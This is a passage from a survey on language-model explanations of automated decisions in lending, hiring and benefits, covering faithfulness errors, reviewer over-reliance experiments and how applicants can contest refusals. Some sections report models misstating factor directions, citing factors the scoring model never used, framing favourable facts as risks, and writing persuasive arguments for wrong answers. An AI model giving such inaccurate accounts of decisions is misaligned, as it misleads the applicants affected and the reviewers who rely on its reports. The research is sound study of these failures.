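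The errors can also fall more heavily on one group. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years' work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. That level of experience was more common among the women (53 percent) than the men (26 percent), so the model got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37 percent of the women, compared with 70 percent of the men. Changing the employee's stated age group made no real difference to its accuracy.

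Sometimes the language model had no good reason to report. For a third of the students, all three factors pointed towards passing, even though they had been assigned to remedial classes. Two models then presented favourable facts as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties. This was probably more common in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted 10 percent risk of failing. A bank could avoid much of the problem by giving the language model only the factors that raised the applicant's risk score, which are the ones that belong in a refusal letter.

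The language models also cited factors that the scoring model had not used. The instructions stated that the scoring model had not used the students' health, but GPT-4o mini mentioned health to 28 percent of those in poor health, and in nearly half of these cases it said that health had affected the outcome. In a credit letter, this would break the American rule that a lender may cite only factors its system scored.

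Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a less obvious mistake. It assured 38 percent of non-white law school applicants, but only 12 percent of white ones, that race and gender had played no role in the decision. The assurance was true, but explanations were limited to 250 words, and those that included it covered less of the applicant's other data.

### Checking the letter before it goes out

A bank can run the researchers' test on every letter before sending it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 explanations, deliberately chosen as the worst of four sets that one model produced. Of these, 31 had at least one wrong value, direction or position. In the paper's simplest system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims from each text, a program compared them with the table, and the model rewrote any text with errors. By the system's own count, the number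 of unfaithful explanations fell from 30 to 3.

The same checker guided the rewriting and counted the remaining errors, so the total would leave out any error it missed. In an earlier validation, such a checker sometimes flagged correct texts but missed no errors. When He and Martens added a step to make the writing flow better, the explanations put the factors in the wrong order more often on four of the five datasets.

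A letter that passes the check matches the bank's Shapley shares, but it will also repeat any fault in them.

### A true reason that is not enough

Some decisions follow fixed rules, so a researcher can calculate every reason for them exactly. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, used rules for American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and for access to computer systems. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and already owns a suitable home. Either fact alone is enough for a refusal. A language model cites only the assets, so the family reduces them, applies again, and is refused again because of the home.

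Arunkumar V asked 20 language models to explain refusals and checked whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the decision. Among refusals with several possible reasons, the strongest commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts to reverse the decision in 92 to 99 percent of cases. The smallest open models did so in 23 to 70 percent. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84 percent. All the weaker models did better when asked for every rule that caused the refusal.

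The explanations also depended on whether the model had the rules. Gemma 4 31B, a strong open model, cited enough facts in 97 percent of cases when it had the rules and in 58 percent when it saw only the application and the decision. On public housing, the rate fell from 100 to 15 percent. A company that gives a language model a refusal and asks for a suitable letter, without supplying the rules or the attributions, is likewise asking it to explain a decision without the rules.

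A second language model is a poor safeguard if the company asks it whether the stated reasons are correct. Arunkumar V asked three models this question, and they approved 84 to 89 percent of the explanations and could barely identify those that would leave a person who acted on them with another refusal. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model identified these explanations almost perfectly.

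### What the firm claims when it sends the text

In its letter, the employer says it rejected the applicant because she lacked software experience. The employer cannot know from the text alone whether this is true, because the model could have written the same sentence after rejecting her for her age. Under the GDPR, a company that automates such a decision must describe the procedure it actually applied, and the AI Act classes employment as a high-risk use. Evidence that a model's explanations are usually informative would not establish that this letter is true. The employer would need to test its own model on its own applications and record the exact input, because small changes to the input can alter the answer.

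An employee who makes the decision themselves can instead treat the model's self-explanation as an argument to evaluate, as Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest. If the employee checks the application, finds that the software experience is missing, and rejects the applicant for that reason, the letter truthfully reports the employee's reason. It still leaves out whatever led the model to recommend a rejection, and the employee might never have considered one without that recommendation.

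The bank can compare every sentence of the letter with its own table, so it has less excuse for sending a false one. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept using language models to make faithful explanations readable, provided that the organisation constrains and verifies the output. For an American notice, the bank may not need a language model. "Level of debt; delinquent credit obligations" comes straight from a list of factors. A language model that expands it into three paragraphs adds claims about direction and cause that Regulation B does not require and that may be wrong.

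## Do explanations make reviewers accept wrong recommendations?

An employee who treats a language model's explanation as an argument must be willing to reject it, which experiments suggest is hard. People who see an explanation usually accept the system's advice somewhat more often and rarely get much better at telling right advice from wrong. But the increase in how often they accept wrong advice is often small or statistically uncertain. In one experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, explanations helped people catch many more of the system's errors.

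### Measuring reliance

A researcher who wants to know whether explanations cause over-reliance has to use cases where she knows which advice is right. She counts how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. For a yes-or-no decision, these two shares and the quality of the advice determine the joint accuracy, which is the share of final decisions that are right:

**Joint accuracy** = r × A + (1 − r) × (1 − W)

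- r is the share of the advice that is right.
- A is the share of right advice that people accept.
- W is the share of wrong advice that people accept.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, and half of them also saw explanations of the advice. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time. Participants saw the advice from the start and made only one decision per car, so "accepting" the advice means only that their decision matched it. Some would have reached the same decision without it.

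Participants accepted right advice in 69.9 percent of cases without explanations and 74.6 percent with them. Their acceptance of wrong advice (W) rose from 60.0 to 62.3 percent. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second was not and may be due to chance. Joint accuracy rose from 62.4 to 65.4 percent.

The same rates can be applied to better or worse advice. The last column leaves out the uncertain change by keeping overriding at 40.0 percent:

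| Share of advice that is right | No explanations | With explanations | With explanations, overriding unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.9% | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| 30% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 50.4% |

Explanations raise joint accuracy in both calculations when the advice is good. When the advice is right only 30 percent of the time, they lower joint accuracy slightly, but only if they really do make people override the advice less often. This estimated drop is therefore only illustrative. It also assumes that people would respond to a mostly wrong system as they did to a mostly right one.

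Joint accuracy can rise even if nobody gets better at spotting errors. A participant who accepted all the advice on the cars would have been right 75 percent of the time, compared with the 65.4 percent that people achieved with explanations. They improved mainly by agreeing more often with a system that was more accurate than they were. If a bank's model is right more often than its reviewer, an explanation that persuades her to confirm everything would raise joint accuracy but remove the only check on the model's mistakes. Joint accuracy also treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad.

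### Why trust ratings are not enough

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than finding cases with known answers, but their replies are a poor guide to what they do. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) compared language model responses that had genuine justifications, fake ones or none. When people ranked the responses side by side, they trusted those with a justification more. When they rated each response separately, the average was close to 4 out of 5 and the differences disappeared. Separate ratings are closer to the work of a bank reviewer, who normally sees one recommendation at a time.

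Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that people's sense of being helped by an explanation can be misleading. They asked high school graduates to judge whether a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were right. Some participants also saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it wrote before answering. When participants found the trace helpful, they judged 87 percent of the answers to be right, and 56 percent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 36 percent of the answers to be right, and 67 percent of their judgements were correct.

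Reviewers' confidence is also a poor warning sign of mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who had supporting material still reported average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they were wrong.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 208 people trusted an AI system and how often they followed it when checking factual claims. People who trusted the system more followed it more often, but differences in trust accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed it. Even this link is doubtful, because the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of its three groups, which is hard to reconcile with the positive correlation overall.

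### Acceptance rises more than judgement improves

Researchers first studied these effects with explanations such as feature attributions, which a bank might show beside a credit score. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, correct or incorrect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors. Participants concentrated on the model's reasoning and paid less attention to the case.

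Schemmer and colleagues (2022) combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations produced no further improvement. This result is an average, so explanations could still have helped in some tasks and harmed performance in others.

Explanations written by language models have had similar effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with the help of a model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation without sources, people answered correctly only 17.2 percent of the time.

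In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to the reviewer's. Their 320 participants read short records of individuals and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Three quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

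Participants given neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than those given none, but their decisions were no more accurate. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, but the researchers had not planned in advance to analyse right and wrong predictions separately, so this finding is weaker evidence than the overall result. Participants also learned after every decision whether it had been right, so a lack of feedback is less likely to account for the extra reliance.

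Participants relied on the model most when its explanations were neutral and less when they were extremely persuasive, perhaps because they found the exaggerated language suspicious. About 30 percent of participants who saw only the model's prediction or a neutral explanation outperformed the model, compared with about 23 percent of those who saw a persuasive explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant.

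Palod and colleagues claim more than their figures support. They assigned 25 people to each of five groups and gave everyone eight answers to judge, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw an argument that each answer was correct, and accepted 74.0 percent of the right answers, against 60.4 percent in the first group, and 58.0 percent of the wrong ones, against 54.2 percent. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the increase in wrong answers accepted amounts to roughly four judgements. People who saw reasoning traces accepted no more of the wrong answers than the first group did, although Palod and colleagues conclude that traces increase acceptance whether or not an answer is correct.

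The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, in the group without explanations, because that group also accepted fewer right answers. An explanation can therefore lower false trust while making people accept more wrong answers.

Another group saw arguments both for and against each answer. They accepted 46.9 percent of the wrong answers and 67.7 percent of the right ones, better on both counts than people who saw only the answers. This result is also uncertain because the groups were small, but it is a useful contrast to the result for one-sided arguments.

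Warren and colleagues found no measurable effect on acceptance. Their participants judged eight claims, and the system was wrong about half of them. One group saw an explanation of the system's verdict, another saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Everyone could open the two documents on which the system had based its verdict, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether the system was right or wrong. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so it counts only once.)

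The following table compares acceptance without and with an explanation:

| Task and explanation | Right advice accepted (%) | Wrong advice accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Car prices, reasons for the advice | 69.9 → 74.6 | 60.0 → 62.3 |
| Exam problems, argument for the answer | 60.4 → 74.0 | 54.2 → 58.0 |
| Exam problems, reasoning trace | 60.4 → 75.0 | 54.2 → 54.0 |
| Fact-checking, explanation of the verdict | 72.8 → 76.1 | 35.5 → 39.5 |
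| Fact-checking, explanation of the uncertainty | 72.8 → 71.4 | 35.5 → 32.1 |

Acceptance of correct advice rose in four of the five rows. Acceptance of wrong advice changed by at most about four percentage points, and fell in two rows. None of these experiments establishes a large increase in over-reliance or shows that ordinary one-sided explanations protect people from it.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

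Even if explanations have a modest effect on average, they can make some wrong answers much more believable. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated possible answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers used GPT-4o to write arguments for and against both the accepted answer and a wrong one, and collected 3,000 ratings.

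Arguments in favour of an answer raised the average rating of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered that of right answers, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. The researchers suggest that an argument for something obvious can make people doubt it, because they don't expect anyone to defend it. Arguments against right answers had the largest effect, lowering their ratings by more than a point. A language model can therefore shift opinion about questions that need no special knowledge, whichever side it argues for.

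These participants rated plausibility and did not decide whether to take advice. GPT-4o wrote the arguments on request, so they were not explanations of its own answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this research and, drawing on Fan and colleagues (2026), add that persuasive reasons for wrong answers may make errors harder to detect.

People rely less on an AI assistant after seeing it make mistakes, but it can still often persuade them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered scientific reasoning questions with an AI assistant and learned the correct answers afterwards. They relied less on an assistant that had been unhelpful than on a helpful one, but after four errors in a row, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 61 percent of the time. The paper suggests that participants may have had little confidence in their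 own answers, or that such questions suit a language model's dense style of argument.

### The cost of checking

A reviewer can usually find a wrong recommendation only by checking it, which takes time. It is worth her while to check if

q × B > C

where q is how likely she thinks it is that the recommendation is wrong, B is what she gains by catching an error, and C is the effort of checking.

Suppose a reviewer thinks one recommendation in 20 is wrong, values catching an error as much as saving 40 minutes of work, and needs five minutes to check a recommendation. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes, so she doesn't check. If an explanation points her to the relevant line in the credit file and cuts the check to one minute, checking becomes worthwhile. But if the explanation also convinces her that only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the expected gain falls to 0.4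 minutes, and she again doesn't check.

Explanations can therefore reduce over-reliance by making recommendations easier to check, or increase it by making checks seem unnecessary. The title of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) states the first possibility. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* draws on work by Fok and Weld, which suggests that transparency helps most when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer.

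In the LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations by a language model raised people's overall accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 percent. With explanations, people agreed with 89.2 percent of the system's right answers, compared with 62.5 percent without them. When the system was wrong, they still answered correctly 47.5 percent of the time with explanations, compared with 27.5 percent without. These figures imply that the system was right 60 percent of the time, so people with explanations did better than if they had accepted every answer.

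An LSAT question usually contains all the information needed to answer it, so people can check each step of an explanation against the text. They can't check an explanation of a used car's price in the same way. The researchers point out that their car-price explanations described how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. The difference between the two results fits the account based on how much effort checking takes, but the experiments differ in many other ways and did not test that account.

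Explanations can also replace checking. In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83 percent of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one. This reduced checking did not measurably increase acceptance of wrong verdicts. The documents were one click away on the same screen, and participants said they opened them when an explanation seemed flawed. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that offered links to outside sources, where people clicked on at least one only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

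An attribution makes it easier to find a wrong input than a badly weighted one. If the loan reviewer's screen shows "three missed payments", she can open the credit record and may see that the payments belong to another customer. If it shows that a recent change of address added 0.08 to the score, she can confirm that the applicant moved, but she cannot tell whether 0.08 is a sensible amount.

### Expertise and stakes

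Reviewers also need knowledge of the subject to check an explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a doctor would notice the faulty reasoning behind it. In the car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice.

Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each problem was. When people said they knew the answer, they judged 80 percent of the system's answers correctly without an explanation, and no type of explanation improved on this. When they thought they might solve the problem with more time, they judged 47 percent correctly without an explanation and between 52 and 64 percent with one. Explanations may be most useful to people who can follow an argument but could not easily have produced it. This is tentative, because dividing small groups by familiarity leaves few judgements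 in each category.

None of these experiments varied the stakes. The account based on the effort of checking suggests that reviewers would check more if errors had worse consequences for them. At a bank, a wrongful refusal harms the applicant rather than the reviewer, while a wrongful approval may lead to a default with the reviewer's name on the file. A self-interested reviewer would therefore check recommendations to approve more carefully than recommendations to refuse, whatever explanations the bank gives her.

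### Are longer explanations worse?

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long text explanations tend to believe whatever sounds plausible without examining it closely. These findings alone don't show that long explanations are worse than short ones, because that requires comparing different lengths. Experiments that did so have produced conflicting results.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested explanations of three lengths. Longer ones made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also much less confident when an explanation began with an admission that the model was unsure than when it sounded certain. A bank could therefore affect its reviewers' confidence by changing a few words of an explanation, even if its length and reasons stayed the same.

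In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), people had to detect a question-answering system's errors. Longer explanations helped more than concise ones when people read them on a screen, but worked worse when people heard them. Summaries of the long explanations did not help listeners either. The researchers conclude that a short explanation can also be hard to follow if it is packed with information.

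In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one group saw full reasoning traces and another saw summaries of them. People who saw the full traces accepted more right answers (75.0 percent, against 66.0) and slightly more wrong ones (54.0 percent, against 51.0). The difference for wrong answers is again only a few judgements, so it isn't good evidence that the extra length increased over-reliance.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who saw more detail overrode wrong advice less often. All participants saw overall advice about each car, and half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Those who saw the verdicts overrode wrong advice in 35.8 percent of cases, compared with 41.9 percent for those who saw only the overall advice. The effect was limited to cars on which the two verdicts agreed, where the rate fell from 37.5 to 25.0 percent.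 The amount of reading was apparently not the cause, because the extra detail took up just as much of the screen when the verdicts conflicted but made no difference.

Participants seem to have taken agreement between the verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A credit tool could mislead reviewers in the same way if one wrong entry about missed payments affects several items in the applicant's record. The tool may then list several reasons to refuse her, which a reviewer could easily mistake for independent evidence.

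The case against extensive explanations is therefore weak. Longer explanations can increase people's confidence without improving their judgement, but they have also helped people find errors. Shorter explanations may not be safer either, because the harmful ones in the experiment that the EDPS cites were limited and easy to read.

### Does it matter whether the explanation is faithful?

A bank would have a practical as well as a legal reason to insist on faithful explanations if they made reviewers better at catching errors. Few experiments come close to testing whether they do. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, fake justifications also raised trust in side-by-side rankings, but the results concern trust, not acceptance of wrong advice. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. However,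 an explanation can be deceptive, misleading people about the subject, without being unfaithful, misstating how the model reached its output, and vice versa.

Palod and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1's own reasoning traces with arguments, written by a different model, DeepSeek V3, that R1's answers were correct. V3 took no part in producing the answers, so its arguments could not be a record of how R1 had reached them. Participants nevertheless found 83 percent of V3's arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent of R1's traces. They accepted similar shares of right answers with both (74.0 and 75.0 percent), but somewhat more wrong answers with the arguments (58.0 percent) than with the traces (54.0 percent).

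Participants could not tell which text came from the model's reasoning trace. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the traces also differed from the arguments in style, and a trace may itself be unfaithful. A proper test would keep the wording and length the same, change only whether the stated reason had driven the output, and count how often people accepted wrong advice.

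*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, however, found that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers, according to Palod and colleagues. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants also said they had spotted errors in the system's logic by reading its explanations. A bank that edits explanations until they read smoothly may remove the flaws that would have made a reviewer suspicious.

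Faithfulness probably matters most once the reviewer decides to check. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of another customer's missed payments. If the screen cites the payments, a reviewer who looks them up can find the mistake. If it cites unstable employment, she looks up the applicant's jobs, finds that the applicant did change employer last spring, and confirms the refusal. She did what the bank asked, but she checked the wrong part of the file because of the explanation. A reviewer who never checks would confirm the refusal in either case.

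### From online volunteers to loan officers

The experiments on cars, exam problems, personal records and fact-checking all recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Sessions typically lasted between 17 and 30 minutes and paid a few pounds or dollars. A loan officer has training, access to the applicant's file and colleagues to ask, which should help her catch errors. But she also has a queue of applications and months to get used to a system that is nearly always right, which may make her more likely to miss them.

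The advice in the experiments was wrong far more often than a bank would tolerate, in a quarter of the car cases and half of the exam and fact-checking cases. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but participants who often see the system fail have good reason to be alert. A bank reviewer who meets five errors in 100 cases may be less alert, so the experiments could understate how often she would accept wrong advice, though they could also overstate it because she has more expertise. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced over-reliance by making people think before they accepted advice, but this took more effort, which busy office staff may be less willing to make than volunteers.

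None of these participants decided whether to refuse someone a loan or a benefit. The closest task was predicting a stranger's income or exam result from a short record, and participants learned at once whether they were right. A loan officer who approves a bad application may eventually see the borrower default. But if she refuses a good one, the bank's records will not show the mistake, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

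## Do explanations help people challenge decisions about them?

A bank's records won't show that it refused a good borrower, so often only the borrower can notice the mistake. To challenge the refusal, she needs facts that count against it. Many explanations instead describe how she could get a different answer next time.

Researchers call advice such as "With 300 euros more income a month, you would have got the loan" recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, contrast recourse with contesting a decision. An applicant who follows the advice accepts that the bank was right to expect her to default. Raising her income makes her more likely to repay, which gives the bank a good reason to lend. An applicant who contests the refusal believes that she would have repaid anyway and that only the bank's decision has to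 change. Huang and Grote, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that people who follow such advice also trust it to describe the model faithfully.

A single counterfactual explanation rarely works as both advice and grounds for a complaint, because advice has to concern things a person can change, and complaints often concern things they can't. For example, "If you were three years younger, you would have got an interview" is useless to a job applicant as advice but may be good evidence of discrimination.

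The wording of an explanation also affects whether people notice errors. Suppose the bank's file lists the applicant's income as 2,000 euros a month, when she earns 2,400. If the letter says she needed at least 2,300 euros, she will see at once that the bank has the wrong figure. If it says she needed 300 euros more, she may start looking for a better-paid job.

### When is a refusal wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues judge the bank by its own aim, which is to lend to people who will repay. They define three decisions:

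- **The normatively correct decision** is to lend if y = 1. Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not.
- **The epistemically correct decision** is to lend if p(x) > τ. Here x is her true data, p(x) is the real probability that someone with this data repays, and τ is the probability that the bank requires.
- **The actual decision** is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here x̃ is the data in the bank's file and p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability.

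If the applicant's score of 0.62 is her estimated risk of default, then her estimated probability of repaying, p̂(x̃), is 0.38. The bank requires this probability to be above 0.5, so it refuses her.

A refusal can be epistemically correct and still be normatively wrong. If 40 of every 100 people with her data would repay, the bank follows its own rule when it refuses all 100, but it turns away 40 good borrowers. A normatively correct decision isn't necessarily morally right. Someone could object to the bank's aim or the level of risk it accepts, but Freiesleben and colleagues set those disputes aside to focus on factual mistakes.

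### Why an odd explanation doesn't prove a mistake

Many researchers expect explanations to expose mistakes by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues pair each of three commonsense rules with an explanation method that could reveal a conflict. A counterfactual may show that the model treats two very similar people differently. LIME may show that a factor that should help an applicant counts against her. An anchor, a short rule that is enough to determine the model's output for similar cases, may show that the model refuses an applicant despite what most people would consider a sufficient reason for approval.

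In the German credit data, a model refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This was the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants. The model had been deliberately allowed to overfit, and it was right in 68 percent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in 70 percent. A bank's model should be less erratic, but the example is a good test of what an applicant could prove even with a very odd explanation.

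She could not prove that the bank should have lent to her. One of their counterexamples, slightly adjusted, shows why. Suppose each applicant has a single characteristic x, between 0 and 1, that equals their real probability of repayment. The bank should lend when x is above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

| Applicant | Real probability | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Correct decision |
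|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| x = 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Lend | Refuse |

An applicant with a score of 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan with 0.26, and objects that such a small difference shouldn't matter. She is right, but the bank's mistake was approving the person who scored 0.26, so correcting it wouldn't get her the loan.

LIME can mislead in a similar way. Near x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the real probability increases. LIME would correctly show the estimate falling, and an applicant would rightly conclude that the model is wrong. But the model is still right to approve everybody between 0.5 and 0.7. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the commonsense rule is correct, conflicts like these show only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. They consider this weak evidence because most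 models contain errors.

A counterfactual can narrow the error down further. If two very similar people deserve the same answer but get different ones, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But any cut-off separates people who are nearly identical, so even a perfect model would produce such pairs. The German example is suspicious because asking for more money helped.

### Three kinds of evidence for one loan

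Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong data, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts that the model didn't consider. The refused applicant could use all three.

She first challenges her data by proving that three missed payments in the bank's file belong to another customer. The bank runs its model again without them. If her risk falls from 0.62 to 0.47, the bank has to lend to her, because it can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. She needs to see her file to do this. Freiesleben and colleagues also want her to have "what-if" access, which would let her submit a limited number of alternative records to the model and see the results.

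Suppose the correction lowers her risk only to 0.52, so the bank still refuses her. She then asks whether another model would have approved her. A bank that trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. The bank trains 100 alternatives by the same process, and 45 of them would lend to her. Freiesleben and colleagues show that

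**Probability that a model trained this way misjudges her** ≥ the smaller of the share that would lend and the share that would refuse

Here the smaller share is 45 percent. If the bank should refuse her, 45 of the 100 models are wrong, and if it should lend, 55 are wrong. The formula assumes that her data are correct, so the bank should correct her file before using it.

The formula gives only the smaller share, so the result is 5 percent whether 95 models would lend to her and 5 would refuse, or the reverse. She has a much stronger case in the first situation, because the bank's model is in a small minority, so she should ask for both shares. Models also often split evenly on applicants near the cut-off. If the bank reverses every such refusal, it in effect lowers its standard, because nobody contests a narrow approval.

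Her last argument is about her recent move, which raised her risk score. She moved because she inherited a flat, and she no longer pays rent. The model has no input for this, so its estimate might be right for people with the same recorded data but wrong for her once the flat is taken into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence and consider it the strongest kind, because it comes closest to showing whether she will repay.

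It is also the hardest to use. The bank has no model that includes the flat, so she has to persuade an employee that the flat makes enough difference. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a perfect model with more information makes, on average, no more mistakes than a perfect model with less, which supports her case. But the proof holds only for a cut-off of 0.5, which this bank uses. A bank that lends only above 0.9 may make more mistakes with more information, because it may start refusing people who have an 89 percent chance of repaying. The proof also assumes that the bank has the extra information about everyone, whereas applicants will volunteer only what helps them.

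Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence when a decision is fully automated. The right to express a point of view would cover the flat, and the duty to correct inaccurate data supports access to the file. They also read the right to an explanation as including what-if access and the disagreement among models. That reading goes well beyond the Court of Justice's judgment in the Vienna case. The Court wanted CK to be able to challenge the decision, but it let the Austrian court accept something close to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues would not consider enough on its own.

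### Enough to get a review

For Huang and Grote, an explanation that shows a serious possibility of error should be enough to make the bank review its decision, even if it isn't enough to overturn it. By this lower standard, the applicant who would have got a larger loan but not a smaller one could reasonably demand a review. The other paper's standard is for reversing a decision rather than reviewing it, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

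Huang and Grote also discuss discrimination, where a counterfactual can be powerful evidence. If a bank would have approved a woman's application had she been a man, she has a strong complaint, even if her debt affected the score more. They argue that she should be able to rely on any true counterfactual of this kind, not just the one with the smallest change.

The bank would have to check many combinations of characteristics to rule out discrimination. A model might still refuse her if she were white, or if she were a man, but approve her if she were a white man. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations to check, and five give 31.

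Even so, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals as they are normally used. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual exposes the mistake only if it happens to include that ratio. The bank could find the error more reliably by showing her the record and asking whether it is correct.

In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation given is that he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation helps him because he can see from it which assumption to dispute. Someone without his medical knowledge would probably miss the mistake.

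They propose letting people choose their own counterfactual questions, with help from a case worker who knows the subject and the model. Organisations would have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. The proposal is very similar to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, although the two papers differ on how much counterfactuals can prove.

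What-if access would also help with unfaithful explanations. Suppose the letter gives unstable employment as the reason for refusal, but the model never used it. The applicant enters ten years in the same job, and her score stays at 0.62. This gives her a reason to doubt the letter that she couldn't have got from reading it. An unchanged score isn't proof, since another factor might be enough on its own to produce the same penalty, but it would justify asking the bank to show how employment affected her score. She would need to see the score itself, because an unchanged refusal would be much weaker evidence.

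### Knowing why a factor counts

Vredenburgh (2022) gives a broader defence of explanations in *The Right to Explanation*, arguing that people have a moral right to them because of their interest in "informed self-advocacy". This includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers responsible for mistakes. People can't easily avoid banks, employers or public authorities, so she thinks these institutions are legitimate and fair only if people can do all this.

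Her main example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint about the tests.

Vredenburgh argues that most people need explanations as well as evidence to challenge a decision. Behm never received an explanation, but his father is a lawyer and complained anyway. Most people don't have that help. Someone who only knows that she failed a personality test may not realise that there is anything to object to. She also needs to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job, so that she can argue that it isn't.

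The loan applicant is in the same position. If the bank gives only "length of residence" as its reason, which would satisfy Regulation B, she learns that the move mattered but not why. If it adds that people who have recently moved default more often, she knows what her evidence about the flat has to rebut. An explanation can therefore help her find the overruling evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues want her to submit, even though the explanation alone can't justify a reversal.

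Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation must be true and understandable, and that a false one is useless or harmful. To keep the burden reasonable, she would require organisations to describe only the general rules behind their decisions, and would give people free expert help. She thinks a simpler version of a complex algorithm can often provide these rules.

She illustrates this with an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits. It assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six. The system would assign her 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which she had no income and was entitled to benefits. The worker could spot the mistake from a one-sentence description of the rule, without seeing any code.

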